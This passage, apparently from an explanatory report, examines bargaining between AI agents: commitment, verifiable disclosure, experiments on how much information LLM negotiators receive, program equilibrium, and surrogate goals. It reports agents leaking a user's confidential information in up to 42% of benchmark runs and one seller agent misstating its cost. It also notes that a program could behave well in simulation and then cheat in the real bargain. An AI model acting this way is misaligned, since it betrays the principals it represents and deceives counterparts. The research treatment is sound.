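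Each firm does best by sending a fixed agent against a flexible one and a flexible agent against a fixed one. If they choose simultaneously and neither has a reason to expect the other to yield, in the symmetric equilibrium each sends a fixed agent with probability 5/21, or about 24%. On average, they then realise 76% of the maximum surplus and each gains 0.063, less than the 0.070 each would get if both sent flexible agents. Vincent Crawford's 1982 theory of disagreement covers a related case, in which rational parties can also deadlock because they commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down.

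Toughness helps in these examples because the other side can see it. If the seller can't see the buyer's limit of 0.46, it asks for 0.5 as usual, the agent refuses, and the buyer misses out on a gain of 0.1. Announcing the limit doesn't help either, because any buyer could claim to have one. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that contracts between principals and their agents often don't work as commitments when the other side can't observe them.

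AI agents seem well suited to holding a position, but a firm tone doesn't guarantee that they will keep to a limit. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), they can stay dominant when faced with emotional appeals that might soften a human negotiator, and a hostile encounter doesn't affect how they begin the next one. But some of the models that Bergemann and colleagues tested sold at a loss when they faced a stronger buyer. A principal can also rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds, so a counterpart that expects this has good reason to wait.

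### Did tough instructions pay?

Instructions to bargain hard brought little or no gain in Anthropic's two markets. Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively, for example by opening with lowball offers. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of such instructions on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that, Anthropic estimated the difference at about $1, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

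That adjustment may remove part of the effect of toughness, because naming a high price is one way to be tough. It is still necessary, because people with more valuable belongings will name higher prices whatever their style. The experiment has too few participants to separate the effect of toughness from the effect of the belongings' value.

The models could follow instructions about style. One participant wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the market. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

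In Project Swap, ruthless agents had a small advantage of 0.02, partly because other agents conceded. NDTV Profit reports that the more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one. The advantage could shrink or disappear if most principals chose ruthless agents.

These results are consistent with Schelling's theory, because the instructions changed how the agents behaved without giving the other side proof of a binding limit. The agents in Project Deal met through posts on a Slack channel, where a lowball offer looks the same whether or not the agent is free to raise it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect toughness to do much more than trade a lower chance of a deal for a better price, and the tournament found that tradeoff.

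This evidence suggests that a principal would do best with an agent that runs on the best available model, knows its principal well and is friendly enough to avoid a breakdown in negotiations. Principals may not choose that way, however. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as trading off the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Participants in Project Deal could see the effort they saved, but apparently not the money a weaker model cost them. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that capable agents could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but could also widen the gap if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

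The incentives would change if agents could show each other their instructions. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. The document is meant to keep the agent within its mandate. But if the other side can read it and trusts that the principal won't amend it, a low spending limit becomes the kind of visible commitment that Schelling described. Each principal would then have a reason to sign a harsher mandate than they want, and two harsh mandates could rule out a deal that both principals would have accepted.

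## Does telling agents more about each other help?

Revealing hidden facts may prevent missed deals, but only if the other side can verify them, since any buyer can claim a low valuation. Even verifiable facts may do harm, because an agent that learns how much its counterpart could concede may demand all of it.

### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose owners of used machines sell to competing buyers. A machine is equally likely to be worth 2, 6 or 10 to a buyer and is worth 1 less to its owner, so every sale creates a surplus of 1. If owners can't prove what their machines are worth, buyers pay the average value of the machines on sale. That would be 6 if all owners sold, but an owner who values a machine at 9 won't sell for 6. The remaining machines are worth 4 on average, so owners who value theirs at 5 won't sell either. Only the worst machines sell, and the parties lose two thirds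 of the surplus they could have created.

Now suppose every owner has a free certificate of the machine's worth that nobody can fake. Economists call showing it verifiable disclosure.

- If all owners kept quiet, they would get at most 6. The owner of a machine worth 10 does better to show the certificate.
- Buyers then know that an uncertified machine is worth 2 or 6, so they pay at most 4. The owner of a machine worth 6 shows the certificate too.
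- An uncertified machine must now be worth 2, so the last owner gains nothing by hiding the fact.

All the machines sell, and the parties realise the whole surplus. Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. He credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The buyer assumes that any missing information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

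Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones. An agent that can read a supplier's entire file would be harder to influence in this way.

### What keeps facts hidden

Proof can cost too much to be worth buying. If a certificate costs 1.5, the owner of the best machine would be left with 8.5 after selling it for 10, but keeping the machine is worth 9 to them. So nobody buys a certificate, and again only the worst machines sell.

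Buyers may also doubt that a silent owner has any proof to show. Milgrom's result requires the buyer to detect withholding, so the buyer must be able to check even a statement like "I have told you everything I know". Suppose half the owners of each kind of machine have no certificate. Good machines without one then stay unsold, and the parties get only two thirds of the surplus. If all owners had to sell at any price, uncertified machines would be worth 5 on average, so an owner with proof that a machine is worth 2 would hide it. Bargaining agents could easily face this problem, since a buyer's agent can show a rival offer but can hardly prove that it has none.

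Proving one fact can also expose a weakness, which is why the strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example kept inspectors out.

### Proving just enough

The machine owners gain from proof because buyers compete. A party facing a single counterpart that sets the price has less reason to reveal everything. In the running case, suppose the buyer knows that the seller's cost is 0.4. The seller asks 0.7, and a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 declines. If that buyer proved its exact valuation, the seller would ask 0.6 and they would trade, but the buyer would gain nothing.

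Glode, Opp and Zhang (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Bilateral Transactions*, show that the informed party does best to prove only part of what it knows, and that it can do so in a way that makes trade efficient. For example, the buyer could prove only which of these ranges contains its valuation: 0.7 to 1, 0.55 to 0.7, 0.475 to 0.55, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above. By the same calculation as before, the seller's best price is the bottom of the range. A buyer whose valuation is 0.6 proves that it lies between 0.55 and 0.7, and buys at 0.55.

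| What the buyer proves | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.045 | 75% |
| A range | 0.12 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Its exact valuation | 0.18 | 0 | 100% |

Both sides gain from the vaguer proof. Glode and colleagues suggest that similar incentives may help explain why credit rating agencies publish coarse grades when the companies they rate pay them, but continuous scores when investors pay.

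### Knowing the limits but not the price

If both agents know that the seller's cost is 0.4 and the buyer's valuation is 0.6, neither can bluff about its limit, but they still have to settle on a price. In Rubinstein's game the order of offers determines the price, but in less structured bargaining nothing does. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes this as a coordination problem. Each side wants to insist on as much as the other will concede, and any price between the two limits can be an equilibrium if both expect it.

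Suppose they use the double auction, and each agent names either 0.45 or 0.55. An agent that holds out (the seller by asking 0.55, the buyer by bidding 0.45) gets a better price if the other gives way, but loses the deal if the other holds out too. In the symmetric equilibrium, each holds out half the time, so a quarter of the time they fail to trade even though both knew there was a surplus to share.

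Exact information can make agents bolder. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit risks losing the sale every time it asks for a little more. If it knows the limit is 0.6, it can ask for 0.59, and the only remaining risk is that the buyer will refuse on principle or hold out for a lower price.

### Ten models with three levels of information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Mete Erdogan and colleagues tested which effect is stronger in language models. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly pairing each with copies of itself, and varied only what the prompts revealed.

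| Setting | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over one item | Own cost or valuation | Also that a profitable price exists | Both exact numbers |
| Swapping resources | Own value for each resource | Also how the other side ranks them | Also the other side's exact values |
| Double auction | Own cost or valuation | Also the order of the buyers' valuations and of the sellers' costs | All exact numbers |

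The bargaining test used 15 pairs of costs and valuations, drawn from between 20 and 100, in which the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's cost. This surplus was at most 15 in five pairs, between 15 and 35 in another five, and larger in the rest. The agents bargained over each pair once with the seller opening and once with the buyer opening, with a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so a two-message game was a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

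They scored a deal at price p as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², which is 1 for an equal split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. Failing to reach a deal scored 0. For the running pair, a price of 0.5 scores 1, 0.55 scores 0.75 and 0.59 scores 0.19. This score combines efficiency with fairness. Any deal here realises the pair's whole surplus, so the agreement rate is a better measure of efficiency.

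Moving from coarse to full information led to more deals for both GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, but made the division much more lopsided. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, or seven more deals out of 30, while the average score among its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If all the deals in each condition had the same split, those scores would correspond to a change from 70–30 to about 94–6. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

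Lopsided splits usually favored the agent that opened. With two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers that opened took 69% of the surplus under coarse information and 97% under full information. The second figure is close to what theory predicts for a final offer to a buyer whose valuation is known. Most models split the surplus more evenly in longer talks. Among Claude Opus 5.5's fully informed agreements, the score was 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

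GPT-5.1 agents used some of the extra time to demand more. With six messages and full information, 17 of their 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 under coarse information. In 13 of those 17, the agent making that last offer demanded more than it had before.

Whether information helps depends partly on the size of the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models from different companies with each other. Full information improved the score for all six pairings when the surplus was small, but lowered it for every pairing that included GPT-5.1 when the surplus was large. With a small surplus, few prices suit both sides, and the agents need precise numbers to find one. In one negotiation with the least information, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 claimed that 25 was below its cost, then refused 26 from a buyer with a valuation of 26.6. Exact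 information might have saved the deal. With a large surplus, almost any moderate price works, so agents can use exact numbers mainly to work out how much they can demand.

### Prices that no longer meet

In the double auctions, agents lost a large part of the surplus because they had full information. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price in a single round, without talking or seeing the others' prices. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each matched pair followed the same rule as in the two-party double auction.

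Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, realised less of the maximum surplus with full information than with coarse information. The share fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, but Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two points.

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. Under both levels of information, the matched pairs could have realised more than 99% of the surplus if they had all traded. Some pairs failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. Suppose a seller has a cost of 30 and its matched buyer has a valuation of 75. If they know only the rankings, the seller might ask 45 and the buyer might bid 60, so they trade at 52.5. If they know each other's values, the seller might ask 65 because the buyer can pay 75, and the buyer might bid 40 because the seller can accept 30. Each price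 would leave the other side a profit, but the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and lose the surplus of 45.

Under full information, sellers of every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their valuations. The damage was greatest when every worthwhile trade had a wide margin, because both sides had more room to overreach. When some worthwhile trades had only a narrow margin, several models completed more trades with full information.

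After demanding too much, the bargaining agents could still make another offer or accept a poor one, but the auction agents couldn't. This probably explains why the same kind of information raised agreement rates in bargaining and lowered trade in the auction.

### When a bigger share means a smaller surplus

Money lets parties divide a surplus differently without changing its size. The swapping game had no money, so an agent that wanted a larger share had to change what the two agents exchanged.

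Suppose agent A has three units of X to spare, and agent B has three units of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55 per unit, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, it risks a refusal by demanding three Y for one X. But if A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 80 from that trade. A can then quadruple its own gain with a demand that reduces the total gain by a third.

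Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total gain. When copies of GPT-6 Sol negotiated in markets that gave the second agent more scope for extractive counteroffers, full information raised the average number of them from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum surplus, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

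Across all 90 markets with two resources, full information lowered the surplus realised by GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%, and by GPT-5.1 from 97.2% to 88.4%. But it raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had more surplus left to gain, whereas GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already been finding nearly the best trade from rankings alone, so exact values could do little for them except help them claim more for themselves.

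The same reasoning fits the results when the researchers made good trades harder to find. With ten resources, swapping everything each side had in abundance realised only 43–72% of the maximum, and agents had to work out which resources to leave out. Full information now improved the best proposal for all ten models and the realised surplus for nine; GPT-6 Sol's surplus was almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's share rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. The test used only six underlying markets, each repeated with the resource names swapped, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

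Conversation could replace some of the missing information. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points when it started with the least information but only 2.8 with full information.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator instead. The mediator, a third copy of the same model told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade that each side could privately accept or reject. In the same markets, all four models tested did better in direct negotiation with coarse information than with full information, but a fully informed mediator came close to the maximum total gain. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't ask questions.

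The mediator had a different goal and different rules from the negotiators, so keeping the numbers from the negotiators may not be the only reason for the improvement. The mediator also received the true values. A real mediator would have to get them from parties with a reason to lie, which is the difficulty behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

### What people do when they know more

Experiments on people had already shown that extra information can make agreement harder. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) review their 1979 experiment, in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each person had their own prize, and each ticket they held gave them a 1% chance of winning it. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. In one version the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75.

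Standard theory predicts an equal split of the tickets regardless of the prizes, because each player wants more tickets. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average. A 75 to 25 split in that player's favor would have given both the same expected winnings.

Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that the agreements clustered around two points, equal tickets and equal expected money. Because the players knew both prizes, one of them could defend a second split as fair. Crawford describes a later experiment in which players knew each other's prizes in chips but not their value in money. They went back to splitting the tickets about equally.

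In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) separated the effects of what each player knew. One player could win $20 and the other $5. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree.

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had this information | Players didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
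| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Bargaining went worst when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player didn't. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was a ploy. When nobody knew who was informed, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms, but extra disagreements cancelled out the gain.

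People may also refuse a deal because they know it is unfair. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* found that sellers were more likely to accept an unfair offer if the buyer hadn't known it was unfair. Earlier experiments that hid the size of the surplus from one or both sides generally found lower offers and higher acceptance rates.

Full information moved people towards equal expected winnings, but it moved GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 away from an equal split. One reason may be that the bargaining prompts told the models there was no reward for fairness or agreement.

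### Who decides what to reveal?

Erdogan and colleagues supplied the facts in the prompts, so no agent chose whether to disclose its number or could falsify what the other side's prompt said. Agents could still mislead each other in conversation, but the experiments can't show whether they would volunteer the truth, ask for proof or treat silence as bad news. Every bargaining pair had a surplus, so the results don't show whether disclosure would help agents walk away when no good deal exists.

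In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, players could tell each other their prizes, but Crawford reports that $20 players usually refused, even when the $5 player knew that they knew both prizes. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for an equal split of the tickets. They punished silence less severely than Milgrom's buyers would, though the $20 players couldn't prove their claims, so unravelling was unlikely to start.

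Language models sometimes disclose information without being asked. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that bargain for a user against a counterpart with fixed rules. The agent disclosed confidential information in up to 42% of ordinary runs. To measure the effect of disclosure, the researchers inserted a single disclosing sentence into one version of otherwise matched negotiations. The sentence lowered normalised surplus by 0.30 to 0.32 in pairs where the agent hadn't already disclosed confidential information and both versions ended in a deal. Across all pairs, it lowered the deal rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. These losses depend on how the designers programmed the counterpart to use the information, and a different counterpart might use the same sentence to find a deal.

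Adding safeguards to make one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, more discreet reduced breaches of its duties to the user by 7 percentage points, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. A separate software check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't prevent leaks because it didn't read the messages.

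## Can agents that verify each other's code and private facts avoid the loss?

If the seller sets the price, a buyer gains nothing by proving that its valuation is 0.6, because the seller then asks 0.6. The buyer would show that proof to a seller that had already promised to charge the midpoint between their valuations. But the seller would make that promise only to a buyer that was certain to tell the truth, so each wants the other to commit first. Software agents may be able to solve this problem by reading each other's code, because a program can make its promise conditional on the other program's promise.

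### Programs that read each other

The idea is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, a game without private information. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each player gets 1 more by refusing than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each.

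Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) changes the game as follows:

1. Each player submits a program to play for it.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code.
3. Each program then chooses whether to cooperate.

Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise refuse". The programs match, so both players cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program refuses, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

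Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this general result, which is an example of what economists call a folk theorem.

Comparing text is fragile because two programs with the same logic but different spacing would refuse to cooperate. A program could instead cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to have to wait for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives this theory foundations that a computer can check. In the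 paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that saw only part of the relevant information about each other cooperated more as they saw more of it.

### Disclosing only to a matching device

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea to parties with secrets. Each agent learns its type and then submits a device, which is a binding commitment about what to disclose and what to do. Both can depend on the device the other side submits. For the sale of one item, the device could follow these rules:

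- If the other device is the same as this one, disclose the true valuation, and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's.
- Otherwise, disclose nothing and refuse to trade.

In the running case, the two devices match. The seller's device discloses 0.4, the buyer's discloses 0.6, and the two sides trade at 0.5. Neither side has to disclose first. Because the disclosure is verifiable, a device can withhold a number but can't present a false one.

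DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them, where the plan may depend on everyone's types and on a shared random draw. They are interim individually rational if each party, once it knows its own type, expects at least as much from the plan as it could get if the other side punished it as harshly as possible. The punishing side doesn't know the type of the party it is punishing, so one punishment has to be harsh enough for every type.

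The harshest punishment in the sale is refusing to trade, which leaves the other party with 0. Any plan that gives every type an expected gain of at least 0 therefore qualifies, including the fully efficient plan.

The proof is short. If both parties submit the device, both disclose, so they have the information they need to carry out the plan. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's device hides the seller's type and punishes the buyer. By the second condition, the buyer can't expect more from being punished than from the plan, so it has no reason to switch. The devices avoid an infinite loop because each checks which device the other is, without having to work out what the other will do. The converse also holds. If an equilibrium gave some type less than it could get under the harshest punishment, that type would do better by ignoring the other side's device and choosing its best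 action.

### The constraint that disappears

Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem, an efficient mechanism cannot meet three conditions at once: no party expects to lose by taking part, no outsider contributes money, and honest reporting is each party's best choice. Conditional disclosure still meets the first two but removes the need for the third, incentive compatibility.

Suppose a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 faces a seller whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the midpoint plan, the buyer expects to gain 0.09. If it could claim any valuation, it would claim 0.4 and expect 0.12, because the lower prices would more than make up for the missed deals. To make the buyer report honestly, an efficient mechanism that relies on reports would have to leave it the information rent of 0.18 worked out earlier. A buyer that can only disclose 0.6 or stay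 silent needs no extra gain to be honest, so 0.09 is enough.

| Rule, with both valuations uniform from 0 to 1 | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 0.083 | 0.042 | 75% |
| Double auction, straight-line strategies | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84.4% |
| Verified valuations, midpoint price | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |

Even a seller that could otherwise make a final offer has no reason to object to this plan, because its expected gain is the same under both rules whatever its cost. With a cost of 0.4, for example, it expects 0.09 either way. The buyer gets all of the extra surplus.

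Binding commitments alone would not prevent the loss. In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a similar folk theorem for devices that can commit but can't prove their types, and in that theorem the payoffs must still be incentive compatible.

### Proving strength without exposing a weak point

An agent that discloses private facts in a sale risks a worse price, and in a conflict it also risks showing the other side where to attack. In the earlier example, an opponent wins a fight with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A proposer that thinks the two types are equally likely offers 0.2 of the prize, and a strong opponent rejects the offer and fights.

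In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, inspecting the opponent's army also reveals which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the proposer gains 0.05 and the opponent loses 0.1 if the proposer attacks the weak point, but the proposer loses 0.08 if it attacks the other place. A proposer that has to guess would lose 0.015 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack.

If a strong opponent lets inspectors in without conditions, the proposer offers 0.5 to avoid a fight and then attacks the weak point anyway. The strong opponent would do better to refuse inspection and fight, so refusing doesn't signal weakness and unravelling never starts.

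Suppose the opponent's device lets inspectors in only if the proposer's device commits the proposer not to exploit the weak point and to offer 0.55 to a strong opponent or 0.25 to a weak one.

| Disclosure by a strong opponent | Strong opponent gets | Proposer gets | Do they fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Unconditional | 0.4 | 0.55 | No |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |

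A weak opponent also gains, getting 0.25 instead of 0.2. The proposer's average payoff over both types rises from 0.55 to 0.6. The plan works only with verification, because a weak opponent would gain 0.3 by pretending to be strong.

If the inspectors could measure the army without seeing the weak point, unravelling would occur and ordinary disclosure would be enough. But separating the facts doesn't always help. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe warriors camped on a mountain, where a higher camp indicates a stronger force, but an invader would also like to know its location. The strongest reveal themselves, the others stay hidden, and some of those who hide end up in fights that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

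Conditional disclosure can also prevent spending on a contest. Suppose two firms compete for a contract by making payments they can't recover, and the one that pays more wins. If their valuations are uniform from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which each firm hides its valuation and pays half the square of that valuation. On average, the firms together spend half of what the contract is worth to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower valuation could pay nothing and the other could win with a token payment. Whatever its valuation, a firm expects to gain from this arrangement, although the one with the lower valuation gets nothing in a given contest.

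### Simulations that have to end

The devices in the folk theorem recognise only exact copies of themselves, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's programs. A program could simulate the other program to see what it would do, but if both did this, neither would finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but sooner or later one of them cooperates outright. The program simulating it then copies that choice, as does each program before it in the chain. If ε is 1%, this takes about 99 simulations on average.

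DiGiovanni and Clifton's program must decide whether to disclose its type and whether to carry out its part of the plan. It can't carry out its part until it has the other side's type, because computing the midpoint requires both sides' numbers. The programs therefore use a shared random signal, so that they all disclose and cooperate unconditionally at the same level of simulation. The level is hidden from them because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real bargain.

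The drawback of this solution is that a cheat sometimes benefits from outright cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the cheat gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. A smaller ε lowers this limit but makes the simulations longer. Every program is guaranteed to stop only once the outright choice comes up at two levels in a row, which takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels on average.

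| ε | Most a cheat can gain, as a share of the largest payoff | Average levels before all programs are sure to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 110 |
| 1% | 2% | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 1 million |

The number of program runs can multiply from one level to the next unless the agents store and reuse results. That much computation may be feasible for a ten-line program but not for a large language model. The program also occasionally punishes a party that would have cooperated.

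### When the valuation isn't in the code

Each agent has to know that the other runs the code it showed, and what that code will do. Knowing what the code will do is hard if the agent is a neural network. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will output. Simulation needs no proof, but it shows only what the network does in the cases someone runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that agents trained by different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

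One way around this is to make the commitment with an ordinary program instead of the neural network. For a simple sale, the program is only a few lines long, so a language model could write it, read the other side's and then hand over control. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and write such programs. Some of the programs were cooperative and others deceptive, so an agent would have to read its counterpart's code carefully. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's code, which is more practical than formal proof but less certain.

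The valuation is harder to verify than the code, because it is usually a number that the principal typed into the agent's instructions. Inspecting the agent can confirm that its instructions contain a valuation of 0.6, but the principal might be willing to pay 0.9.

If two principals send agents that truthfully disclose their instructions and trade at the midpoint, each principal must still choose what number to type into those instructions. The typed numbers act as sealed offers, so this is the double auction again. In the straight-line equilibrium, a seller who values the good at 0.4 types 0.517, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 types 0.483. Their honest agents therefore fail to trade, and the average surplus is again 84.4% of the maximum.

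Verification therefore has to cover the facts behind the instructions. Invoices record a firm's costs, and a rival supplier can sign its quote, but there is no comparable record of how much a person likes a piano. A signed quote proves that the buyer has that alternative, but the buyer could be hiding a better one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume a common prior. This hardly matters in a sale at the midpoint, because neither side loses no matter what the other's type is. It matters much more for the two firms that each expected to win 70% of the time in court. If their disagreement comes from different priors, they would still go to court even after reading all of each other's code.

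A party's ability to make a binding commitment may itself be private information. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a party that offers a contract and may later break it. In one example, a borrower that would lose 0.75 by defaulting can credibly promise terms that earn it 0.25, while one that would lose only 0.24 earns 0.16. If the lender can't tell them apart, both earn 0.16 in every equilibrium that survives a standard restriction on beliefs. If this carries over to bargaining agents, a party would gain nothing extra from unusually secure hardware if it couldn't prove it had it, and a certified minimum standard would help more.

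### Agreeing on which deal to make

The folk theorem supports a price of 0.5 for the buyer and seller in the running example, but it supports 0.41 and 0.59 equally well. If the seller's device is set to trade only at 0.55 and the buyer's only at 0.45, the devices don't match and the pair doesn't trade.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) look for a way to limit the damage from such clashes. A safe Pareto improvement changes the parties' strategies so that none of them ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have played. For example, two states heading for war could instead hold a lottery for the territory, with each state's odds matching its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the destruction of war without having to agree on how to divide the territory.

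In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot A is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot B is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot C is worth 1 to each. Failing to agree is worth nothing to either. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, the principals don't meet, even though the assistants can read each other's code.

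DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept if the original demands clash, and the programs choose an efficient outcome from any overlap between their lists. The third slot is a safe addition to both lists. It gives each principal 1, which is the least that principal would get from any efficient outcome, so an assistant can accept it without giving up its chance of a better slot. This assumes, as the proof does, that the other side doesn't become tougher in response to the addition. Both principals then get at least 1.

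The guarantee is much weaker when the parties bargain over money. In the running case, every price from 0.4 to 0.6 is efficient, but the seller gains nothing at 0.4 and the buyer gains nothing at 0.6. The least that either can get from an efficient outcome is therefore 0, the same as from no deal. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, so it can help only after they have solved the disclosure problem.

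Safe improvements seem more useful when a breakdown is worse than no deal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) considers a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a firm leaves a market. The firm tells its agent to respond to a threat to burn the $100 just as it would to the advertising threat. If the rival threatens to burn the money instead, it has the same chance of getting what it wants, but carrying out the threat doesn't hurt the firm. The rival must believe that the agent treats the two threats alike, so this too depends on verification.

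Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents and tested them on 101 scenarios. A simple prompt worked poorly, but fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects in other situations.

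Agents may not need to read each other's code to make mutual commitments. In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues' *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds only if everyone commits. This makes cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and agents trained this way earned more than those trained with several other methods. But the game's environment enforces the plan, and the procedure doesn't verify private valuations. If two agents with hidden valuations used it to agree on a price, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit would still apply.

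### Keeping a number secret and proving it true

Several existing technologies provide part of what these models assume.

| Technology | What it keeps secret | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | Each party's input, except what the result gives away | Nothing about whether the inputs are true |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except the statement to be proved | That the statement holds for certain data, which may themselves be false |
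| Sealed hardware | Everything inside, unless the program releases it | Which program ran, but not whether its inputs were true |

Secure multiparty computation lets two agents calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. They could learn whether the buyer's number exceeds the seller's, and what the midpoint is, without trusting a coordinator. But the computation doesn't check that the inputs are true, so a buyer who values the good at 0.6 can enter 0.4. It replaces the trusted coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof, so their theorem still applies.

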